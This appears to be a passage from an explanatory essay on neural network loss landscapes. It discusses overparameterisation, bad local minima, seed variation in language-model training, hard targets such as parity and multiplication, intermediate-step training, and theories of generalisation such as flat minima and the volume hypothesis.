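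The theorem doesn't say that gradient descent will find the way down. Stronger results do, for even wider networks. For a network with one output and a loss equal to the average squared error, the gradient is:

∇L = (2/n) G e

Here e lists the errors on the n examples, and each column of G is the gradient of the output on one example. If the columns are independent, the loss gradient is zero only when every error is zero, so training can't stall before it fits the data perfectly. In extremely wide networks, the parameters barely move from their random starting values, which keeps the columns independent throughout training. Lavie and colleagues call this the "lazy" regime and note that practical networks are often far from it, because their internal representations change as they learn.

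Language models don't come close to meeting these conditions. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), the largest model has a width of 2,048, and the shortest training runs use 6 billion tokens. Each token is a separate prediction to fit, so the first theorem would require a layer about three million times wider. The second theorem requires at least as many parameters as predictions. But *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 tokens per parameter as the representative ratio for efficient training. A model trained at that ratio, on text it sees only once, is not overparameterised in the sense these theorems need, so they can't explain why its training works.

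### When two extra neurons are enough

Much less extra width may be enough if the pattern in the data is simple. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studies a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 17 neurons. A student with 17 neurons can copy the teacher exactly, so its global minimum has a loss of zero. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so the student can't succeed by memorising a limited set of examples.

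From 10,000 random starts, only 13 per cent of student networks with 17 neurons reached the global minimum, compared with 59 per cent of those with 18 neurons and 99.6 per cent of those with 19. Most of the networks that didn't reach it settled at a few distinct levels of loss.

In a trapped student, one or more neurons point in the opposite direction to the teacher's. The remaining neurons adjust to offset the error, which removes the slope that would have turned the reversed neurons round. With 17 neurons, 27.5 per cent of students ended with one reversed neuron, but with 18 none did. Extra neurons add directions in which the student can escape. A trapped student with 17 neurons returned to the trap when the researchers disturbed it slightly, but moved away if they added a spare neuron first.

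With 18 neurons, nearly 11 per cent of students were still trapped, ending with three reversed neurons. In a separate comparison in the paper, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons succeeded only 77.5 per cent of the time, though training the output weights as well raised this to 99.5 per cent. The benefit of the second extra neuron is therefore uncertain, but both comparisons show a large improvement from the first extra neuron.

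The results also count against the coin-toss calculation. The weight vectors of the 17 teacher neurons are perpendicular to one another, so the network needs at least 17 inputs, and a student with 17 neurons has at least 289 weights. By the coin-toss calculation, a critical point would have about one chance in 10⁸⁷ of being a local minimum. Yet 87 per cent of these students missed the global minimum, and most of them ended in a bad local minimum.

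Huang and colleagues measure extra width relative to the complexity of the teacher network, not the amount of data. A language model might have spare neurons in this sense even if it has fewer parameters than training tokens. But nobody knows how many neurons an exact model of human text would need, and the two-layer networks with random inputs that they study are very different from transformers.

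### Straight paths and connected minima

Researchers can also examine the landscapes of real networks directly. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from a network's starting parameters to its trained ones:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_start + α θ_end

If the line crossed a series of bad valleys, the loss would rise and fall as α went from 0 to 1. In most of the seven models tested, including image classifiers and a network that predicts text, the loss only fell, so someone who knew the right direction could have lowered the loss all the way by moving in a straight line.

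There were two exceptions. An image network had a low barrier near its starting point. In a generative model of images, the line crossed a local minimum with a high loss, but training had curved around it. Training doesn't generally follow the straight line, so a smooth line shows only that an easy route existed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that they tested only networks that performed well, which may have been the easy ones to train. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report that later researchers could systematically break the pattern by changing the optimiser and the learning rate.

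The straight line between two separately trained networks usually does cross a barrier. In 2018, however, Felix Draxler and colleagues and Timur Garipov and colleagues found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stayed almost constant. Sun and colleagues describe how Garipov's team joined two solutions, θ₁ and θ₂, for a 164-layer image classifier:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ψ + t² θ₂

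The curve starts at θ₁ and bends towards a third point, ψ, before ending at θ₂. The researchers used gradient descent to find the ψ that minimised the average loss along the curve. The solutions turned out to be parts of one connected region of low loss, although they had looked like separate minima.

A small extension of the two-parameter example shows how extra neurons can connect minima. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have zero loss, but any path between them has to cross a point where one parameter is zero and the loss is ½. Now add a second pair of parameters, so that the output is w₁w₂ + w₃w₄, and start at (1, 1, 0, 0). The network can change the signs of w₁ and w₂ while its output stays at 1:

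1. Raise w₃ to 1. This has no effect because w₄ is zero.
2. Lower w₂ to 0 while raising w₄ to 1 at the same rate.
3. Move w₁ from 1 to −1. This has no effect because w₂ is zero.
4. Lower w₂ to −1 while returning w₄ to 0 at the same rate.
5. Return w₃ to 0.

The spare pair produces the output while the first pair changes sign. However, a path of constant loss doesn't show that the loss is as low as possible, because both networks could be on a plateau above the global minimum.

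### Agreement between language models

If getting trapped depended on luck, retraining a language model with a different random seed should sometimes give a much worse result. The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

Final loss varies little across seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model five times and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the final loss. A difference of that size changes the typical probability of the right token by about 0.3 per cent of its value. The spread was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. For a 300-million-parameter model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the order of the text varied, and almost as large when only one of them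 varied.

Training settings can matter far more than the seed. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on many passes through the same text. Tuning the batch size and the settings that go with it lowered the loss on held-out text from 3.124 to 2.977. That difference is about 18 times the standard deviation of 0.0082 across seeds, though that deviation was measured on a different model.

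Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, report larger gaps between seeds for a model with 124 million parameters. Runs differed by 0.011 on average when only the starting parameters changed, and by 0.016 when only the order of the text changed. But these figures are averages over all of training, so they include temporary fluctuations. Training also follows a very regular course overall. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. The rescaled curves can differ by less than the curves of a single model trained with different seeds.

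Some training runs do go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 runs, ten at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, and found two outliers at the largest size in which the loss had suddenly spiked. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), adding noise to the training text led to a lasting rise in the loss for some random seeds, but none of 20 seeds did so on clean text. The loss rose in these failures, whereas it would level off if a network were stuck in a bad valley.

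Models with similar losses can still behave differently. Agreement on individual test answers between van der Wal and colleagues' runs was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions grew more alike again late in training, while smaller models' never did.

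Close agreement in loss between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the earlier landscape, with a good and a bad valley for each parameter, had a million parameters instead of ten, a run from a random start would end with about 500,000 of them in bad valleys, typically give or take 500. The excess loss would therefore vary by only about 0.1 per cent between runs, even though every run would end far above the global minimum. Agreement across seeds shows that training reliably reaches a certain level of loss, but a much lower level may still exist.

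### Low loss is not the lowest loss

An experiment by Hu and colleagues is direct evidence that ordinary training stops above the lowest loss a language model could reach. They trained models with 3.1 billion parameters in two ways on the same budget. One used a well-tuned standard optimiser, and the other stored the direction and length of each row of weights separately. Both versions can represent the same functions, but the second reached an average loss of 2.024 on held-out text, compared with 2.036 for the first, so the standard runs missed a better setting of the weights. The difference of 0.012 is about four times the standard deviation between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues found, though their model was much smaller.

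Pretraining also usually ends because the budget runs out, not because the model has reached a minimum. The formula that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted to their runs implies that training their largest model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion would lower its loss by roughly 0.05. They also found that reducing the learning rate over the last fifth of training lowered the loss further, so the model was not at the bottom of a valley before then.

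For small networks, researchers can compare gradient descent with more powerful methods. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares SGD with a method that also estimates the curvature of the landscape, using four kinds of network trained on images of handwritten digits. For all four, the second method found minima with considerably lower training loss than SGD reached. SGD therefore did not find the global minimum even in networks with only tens of thousands of parameters, although the deeper minima gave worse predictions on new images.

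No one has shown that a large language model has reached the global minimum of its training loss.

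## Solutions that exist but gradient descent does not find

Researchers can tell that every training run misses a better solution only on problems where they know one exists. They have found such problems in small networks, in a logical function called parity, and in the multiplication of four-digit numbers.

### Traps in small networks

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proved that bad local minima exist in one of the simplest non-linear networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs. As with the 17-neuron teacher, a student network learns to imitate a teacher and could reach a loss of zero by copying it.

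Safran and Shamir had no formula for the minima, so they used gradient descent to find candidates. When a run stopped at a loss well above zero, they checked with exact arithmetic that the loss curved upwards in every direction. They could then prove that a true local minimum lay within about two millionths of the stopping point. They did this for teachers with 6 to 20 neurons, using 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. The share of runs that ended in a bad minimum rose steeply with size:

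| Neurons in teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 45.5% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

In experiments, no bad minima appeared when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, though the students tested had no more than 20. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) prove in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that, under some technical conditions, adding a single neuron turns a bad minimum into a saddle point. But the larger network can have other bad minima. In one example, with a nine-neuron student and an eight-neuron teacher, seven student neurons nearly matched seven of the teacher's, while the other two pointed partly away from the teacher's eighth.

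These minima are bad in the technical sense, but their losses are low. Trapped students had an average loss of 0.025 with six neurons and 0.033 with 20, compared with about 1.0 and 3.4 for a model that always gave the teacher's average output. The trapped students' losses were therefore more than 97 per cent lower, which fits Dauphin's conjecture that most local minima are nearly as good as the global one.

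Very wide networks can still have bad minima on flat plateaus. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) constructs such minima and illustrates their shape with the function x²(1 − y²). On the line x = 0, between y = −1 and y = 1, the height is zero and a small step to either side leads uphill, so every point is a local minimum. The line stays at height zero past y = 1, but there a step to either side leads downhill. At (0.5, 1.1), for example, the height is about −0.05. Plain gradient descent would stop on the line because the slope there is zero, though noise from random batches could eventually carry it past y = 1.

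### A function that gives no partial credit

A learner sees the positions of 30 switches and has to predict whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are up, and the other switches have no effect. This function is called parity.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that a small network can represent parity exactly, using only one more ReLU neuron than there are switches in the group. Finding the group is also easy with school algebra, because each observation gives one linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 30 switches, 40 random observations are nearly always enough.

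In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) used gradient descent to train networks that were large enough to represent any parity of their inputs. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs grew, and with around 30 inputs the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The reason is that a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. Suppose the group has ten switches and a learner has identified nine of them. The tenth is up half the time, and it reverses the answer whenever it is up, so the learner predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time. Every other wrong group does equally badly.

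Most rules are easier to learn. Suppose a lamp is on if switches 1 and 2 are both up, or if switches 3 and 4 are both up. It is on in 7 of the 16 possible settings, but always on when switches 1 and 2 are both up. A learner that has noticed only the first half of the rule already predicts better than before, and can go on to learn the second half.

The gradient has the same problem as the guesses. Let G be a bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any parameter setting, the gradient varies very little from one possible secret group to another:

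variance of the gradient across groups ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

With 30 switches there are about a billion possible groups, so the part of the gradient that depends on the group is typically no larger than G/32,768. This bound holds for every architecture. A random batch of B examples adds noise of roughly G/√B, so a batch would need about a billion examples for the noise to be as small as the signal. Local minima and saddle points do not seem to be the source of the failure.

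The problem is easier if only a few switches can matter. Thirty switches form only 4,060 groups of three, so the same theorem allows a much stronger signal.

### Kearns's theorem

In 1998 Michael Kearns proved that no statistical query learner can efficiently learn every parity, since the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of switches. Such a learner can only ask for averages over the data, such as how often the lamp is on when the first switch is up, and the answers may be slightly wrong. Gradient descent on the full data fits this description, because the gradient is an average over examples.

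Roughly, the argument is that different parities are uncorrelated, so if a query measures a quantity between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 100 parities can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it. If the answers can be wrong by 0.1, each query tests at most 100 of the billion groups, and the learner may need more than 10 million queries. With 100 switches, it may need more than 10²⁸.

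Shoshani and Shamir describe two gaps between this theorem and real training. The theorem allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the noise in training is random. It also shows that every learner fails on some parity, but not that any particular parity is hard. They close both gaps for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If random noise perturbs each step, gradient descent from a standard random start needs exponentially many steps to learn any fixed parity, including the parity of all the switches. Their constants are loose. For a run of 1,000 steps, their result gives no guarantee for groups of fewer than about 125 switches, though experiments fail with far fewer.

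The limit doesn't cover every use of gradient descent. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities efficiently with small batches, from a carefully constructed starting point that doesn't depend on the secret group. According to Shoshani and Shamir, such constructions can make the network carry out the algebraic method. In effect, someone has programmed the solution method into the starting parameters, and a random start would practically never contain it.

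Parity is an extreme case of a hypothesis that explains nothing until it is complete, and then explains everything. The Marmont cipher was easier in this respect, because a partly correct key gives partly readable French.

### Hard targets without bad minima

Kearns's theorem doesn't describe the loss landscape in which training fails. Training can fail even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which can compute parity but are simple enough to allow proofs about their loss landscapes.

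These networks are trees with a table of weights at each node. A node multiplies the numbers from its branches in every combination, then passes weighted sums of the products to the next node. Without branching, this is a linear network. A branching node can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and a tree of such nodes computes the parity of all the inputs. Kearns's theorem therefore applies to these networks too.

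Furman and colleagues nevertheless prove that every local minimum is global, with a loss of zero, if four conditions hold:

- The network can represent the target exactly.
- The loss is the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs.
- The connections form a tree, with no loops.
- The parameters have the smallest sum of squares of any setting that computes the same function.

In the two-parameter network, (1, 1) meets the last condition but (2, 0.5) doesn't, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0.5². If the starting point meets this condition, training with infinitely small steps preserves it. Without it, there is still a path from any imperfect setting to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Bad minima can appear if the theorem's conditions fail, so it guarantees nothing about practical networks. But it does show that a target which is hard to learn need not create bad local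 minima.

Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles cause the difficulty instead. If a tree is meant to compute the parity of n inputs and every number in every table is ½, the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight whatever the input. This is a saddle point, and within a small distance r of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). At r = 0.1, that power of r is 10⁻³ for four inputs and 10⁻¹⁷ for 32, before multiplying by the constants.

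Adding a third parameter to the two-parameter example already made its saddle much slower to escape, and further parameters make it flatter still. With n of them, the loss is:

L = ½(w₁w₂…wₙ − 1)²

If all the parameters start at 0.1, they stay equal, and with very small steps each one grows at the rate:

dw/dt = wⁿ⁻¹(1 − wⁿ)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The time the parameters take to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, by which point they are leaving the saddle behind, depends heavily on n:

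| Number of parameters | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 6 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 12,500,000 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, ten parameters would need 125 million steps, and the loss would stay very close to 0.5 for nearly all of them. Someone watching would probably conclude that the network was stuck in a local minimum, although this landscape has no bad local minima. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) studies products of this kind and reports experiments in which some larger linear networks slow down in the same way. Training is much faster if all ten parameters start at 0.5 instead of 0.1. They then pass 0.9 after a time of about 32.

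One way this example is easier than parity is that its gradient, though tiny, points the right way, so AdamW's rescaled steps would escape much sooner. When the target is the parity of a large secret group, the gradient hardly depends on which group it is, and rescaling enlarges the noise as much as the signal.

Furman and colleagues also haven't shown that training stays near the saddle they describe. That saddle arises for the parity of all the inputs, while Kearns's theorem guarantees only that the parity of some subset of the inputs is hard to learn. Flat saddles are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of why training fails in these networks.

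### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is a less artificial example. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. Each example contained only the two numbers and their product. The network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. Its accuracy was no better after 60 passes through the data, and a 12-layer network did equally badly.

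The researchers then trained the same two-layer architecture on examples that included written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until none remained and the network had to give the product directly. After 13 passes, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. A good parameter setting therefore existed for this architecture, but ordinary training had not found it.

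With ordinary training, a model multiplying two four-digit numbers first learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one, then the third lowest. It never learned the four in between. In 12 × 34, the units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4. Bai and colleagues call these totals (8, 10 and 4) running sums. With four-digit numbers, the fourth-lowest digit of the product already depends on ten products of pairs of digits.

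This led the researchers to return to examples without written steps and add a second loss, which trained part of the network to predict the running sum at each digit. These sums gave the network the intermediate results that a person would calculate, and the two-layer network then reached 99 per cent accuracy.

In the network that learned from disappearing steps, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text. The second layer then collected the results required for each digit of the answer. Probes could read the running sums from this network's activations much more accurately than from those of the ordinarily trained network.

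Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a "local optimum". Their evidence is that the loss on the middle digits levels off even though those digits still produce gradients. A local minimum could look like this when training uses random batches, but so could a saddle point or a long, gentle slope. The product of ten parameters stays on a plateau for far longer than any training run in their study. Bai and colleagues do not report testing whether the loss curves upwards in every direction, as Safran and Shamir did to confirm their minima, so "plateau" is a safer description.

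They also say that scaling doesn't help, yet they cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent accuracy on multiplication after fine-tuning. That model differed from theirs in more than size, but it shows that their small networks' failure is not a general limit on transformers.

### Does the difficulty come from the notation?

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on many digits in different parts of the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) replies that the distances between these digits come from writing the numbers in a line. A child doing long multiplication on paper deals with only a few digits at a time.

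Wei arranged binary multiplication on a grid, where each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, four cells contain a 1. Adding the cells with the same place value gives 1, 2 and 1, and carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9. Values move diagonally towards the first column, one cell at a time, and carries move one cell along that column, so every step involves only neighbouring cells.

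A network with 321 parameters took 15 seconds to learn the rule for a single step from numbers with two to six binary digits. It then applied the rule repeatedly and correctly multiplied every pair that Wei tested, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

The result shows how much easier a good representation can make a problem, but this network had much more help than the ordinary transformer. The grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, and the training data gave the correct result of every step. The network learned one step of a known method rather than working out how to multiply from finished answers. Wei tested only binary numbers. The grid was also not enough by itself, since transformers that used the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on numbers longer than those in training.

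Wei also cites a 2024 study that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from zero to 99.9 per cent through a combination of changes to the training and the network. The numbers were still written in a line, so that format can make multiplication harder to learn but doesn't make it impossible.

### Why intermediate steps help

Intermediate steps can provide the partial credit that parity lacks. If the secret group contains 15 of the 30 switches, there are about 155 million possible groups. But if each example also shows the parity of the group's first two switches, then of its first three, and so on, a learner can get each step right before going on to the next. Each result combines only two values the learner already has. Even at the last step, it has only 30 switches and 13 previous results to choose from, which makes 903 possible pairs.

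*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a secret parity this way and then compute it without the steps. As training removes steps from the beginning, the network has to compute a longer and longer parity directly, but at each stage it has already found all but one of the switches it needs. Its predictions are still no better than chance, but the slope of the loss now helps identify the missing switch. In this network, slightly increasing the weight on that switch lowers the loss twice as fast as doing the same for any other switch. From a random start, the slope would almost never be so informative.

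The trained network gives the right parity for every input in a single pass. However, the proof makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because one fixed part of the network already distinguishes odd numbers from even, so the network only has to learn which switches to count.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks with several layers. The steps are grouped into rounds. The first round combines the switches in pairs, and each later round combines the previous round's results in pairs. Sixteen switches need 15 steps but only four rounds. Training removes a whole round at a time, so it has four stages instead of 15. The proof also relies on a specially designed network.

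The same approach works in less idealised experiments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to look at several small images of sloping lines and report whether an odd number of them sloped downwards. Networks that were also trained to report the slope of each line did better after 2,500 steps than networks trained only on the final answer did after 20,000. When each example contained enough images, training only on the final answer made no visible progress.

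Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps around to zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. The transformers failed to learn the task from final totals alone, but they learned it when the training data included written steps, and often still succeeded when those steps were gradually removed. Training on a mixture of short and long workings from the beginning could also teach a network to answer directly, so the gradual order may not be essential. But networks that had stopped using the steps were less reliable on inputs unlike those in training.

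Written steps do not help a network much if it can't learn them. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned addition and subtraction perfectly, but their accuracy on multiplication and division stayed at 8 per cent even after 100,000 training steps. The paper attributes this failure to badly designed workings. When the transformers were taught single-digit multiplication before longer multiplication, and both before long division, while continuing to practise the earlier skills, their accuracy on long division rose to between 56 and 60 per cent.

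In all of these experiments, the people who chose the steps already knew how to solve the problem, as did those who chose the short context that led a network to represent Newton's force. Gradient descent can reach a solution with such guidance, but a scientist looking for an unknown explanation can't write out the steps that lead to it.

Ordinary text contains many intermediate steps, because people write textbooks and worked examples as well as final answers. It also mixes easy problems with hard ones. Both features may help explain why pretraining succeeds at so much, though the small experiments don't establish that they do. If they do, gradient descent is most likely to miss an explanation that predicts nothing until it is complete and whose intermediate steps nobody has written down. This failure would be hard to notice in a language model, because the loss would look normal and be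 only slightly higher than it could have been.

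## Whether equally low loss means an equally good solution

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new cases. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training image classifiers on random labels. When the labels were correct, the same kind of network again fitted every training image, but it also classified new images well. The network's size and training loss were practically the same each time, so neither can explain the difference. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, describe this result as a challenge to the classical theory, which expects a model flexible enough to fit anything to predict badly.

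Ordinary training can also reach a bad solution when the labels are correct. In 2020 Shengchao Liu, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Dimitris Achlioptas trained networks on random labels and then on the correct ones. SGD then fit the correct labels perfectly, but the networks did much worse on new images than networks that started from ordinary random weights. The harm disappeared when the researchers used explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss.

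### Infinitely many perfect fits

Solutions with equally low loss can make different predictions on new inputs. For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and have only one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit this example exactly, but for the new inputs 1 and 0 they predict 1, 3 and 5.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 2). Each step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the second weight is always twice the first. Their sum of squares is 5, the smallest of any weights that fit, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Lavie and colleagues note that this holds for linear regression in general. The loss has no penalty for large weights, so this result comes from the training method and its starting point.

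If training starts at (5, 0), it stays there, because the error is already zero. Starting from random labels is much more complicated, but it also leaves SGD near solutions it would not have reached otherwise. If we add weight decay with a penalty of 0.0005(w₁² + w₂²) and use a learning rate of 0.1, the weights drift from (5, 0) towards (1, 2) and cover 90 per cent of the distance in about 23,000 steps. The prediction for the training example stays within about 0.001 of 5 throughout.

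This improves the model only if the true weights are closer to (1, 2) than to (5, 0). The model's design also affects which weights count as small. Lavie and colleagues fit curves by adding up polynomials, scaled so that the more complicated ones need larger weights. Gradient descent therefore fits most of the data with simple polynomials and uses the complicated ones sparingly, to fit the remaining noise. This preference for simple polynomials comes from the architecture and the training method together. The error on new points is highest when there are as many polynomials as data points, and falls again when there are many more.

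### Flat minima

One popular explanation of why large networks generalise is that SGD finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The loss function shifts slightly on new data, and this shift should raise the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

Gradient descent might avoid narrow valleys because its steps overshoot the minimum. In the earlier two-parameter network, where w₁w₂ should equal 1, the greatest curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, a step near (1, 1) reduces a small displacement in the direction of greatest curvature by a fifth. A step near (10, 0.1) overshoots and makes the displacement nine times larger, so training can't settle there.

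But those two settings compute the same function, so one cannot generalise better than the other, and curvature can't be the whole explanation. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) nevertheless reports that a measure of how much low-loss space surrounds a solution predicts generalisation well in both small and large networks. In the handwritten-digit networks of Yu and Morozov, SGD found solutions with lower barriers between them than the method that estimates curvature did. This remained true when both methods stopped early enough to predict new images about equally well, so the shape of the landscape did not determine accuracy there.

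### Guessing until the network fits

Another account is that good generalisation comes mostly from the network's architecture. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image classifier with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. Every method produced a network that generalised far better than a linear model. If so many methods succeed, good solutions may be easy to find.

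In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew all of a network's weights at random, checked whether it classified every training image correctly, and drew again if it didn't. The networks they found this way did about as well on new images as those trained with SGD. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. Small differences in width can have this effect in high dimensions. A valley that is 10 per cent wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 10⁴¹ times the volume.

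Random guessing is extremely slow. A network that labelled 32 images of two kinds by coin toss would need about four billion guesses to get them all right. *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, reports that their main experiments used 2 to 32 training images from two classes. Their network had over 10,000 parameters and could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so guessing could well have failed badly. They compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Without that restriction, SGD did much better than guessing.

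Peleg and Hein argue that the original comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guessing gave an average test accuracy of 82.8 per cent. SGD reached 83.6 per cent from the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 per cent from standard ones. The original weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network labelled the training images correctly, and learning practically stopped. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found. Although these networks already fitted every training image, SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing.

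This is strong evidence that SGD contributes something of its own when there is little data. Other studies found that volume matters more in other settings. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that most of the low-loss volume had high test accuracy for a tiny network trained to classify points on a spiral. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes newer work by Yang and colleagues with larger training sets. In many of those models, the typical low-loss solution generalised about as well as SGD's or better.

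### How more data changes the comparison

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Guessing weights at random would never fit 600 images from ten classes, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. It takes a random walk through the possible weights and penalizes returning to accuracy levels the walk has often visited. The penalties needed to make the walk visit all levels equally often show how many weight settings each level contains. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1, and some runs still took more than three weeks.

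The smallest of their three networks, with about 76,000 weights, gave these test accuracies on handwritten digits:

| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

As the number of images rose from 30 to 600, the advantage of gradient descent fell from about 30 percentage points to 13.5, and it shrank in most of the other comparisons too. But percentage points exaggerate how fast the gap is closing, because both accuracies are approaching 100 per cent. The typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, though, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Volume clearly explains much of the accuracy with 600 images, but these results don't show that it would explain all of it with more images.

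Theory gives good reason to expect guessing to improve with more data. Suppose that the right function takes up one millionth of the weight space and that every other function is wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs. A given wrong function then fits 200 random examples with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the wrong functions that fit take up on average no more than that fraction of the space. The right function takes up over 1,000 times as much, so a randomly drawn network that fits will almost certainly be right. With only 100 examples, the wrong functions that fit could take up 27 times as much space as the right one.

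This is the same reasoning as in the two-coin example, with each function's share of the weight space as its prior. It works only if the right function's share is not too small. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that simple functions have exponentially larger shares than complex ones. One reason is that many settings of the spare neurons leave a simple function unchanged. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this simplicity bias. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that adding data changes the loss landscape, and so changes which minima have the largest volume. With little data, the largest minima may generalise only moderately well.

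Architecture can also make guessing fail. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies simplified networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. As the networks get wider, guessing eventually does no better than ignoring the measurements, though gradient descent is known to work well on this problem. In linear networks with suitably scaled outputs, guessing becomes perfect as depth increases. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for depth in their image classifiers, and Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks had better typical solutions. These results don't support a general rule about width or depth.

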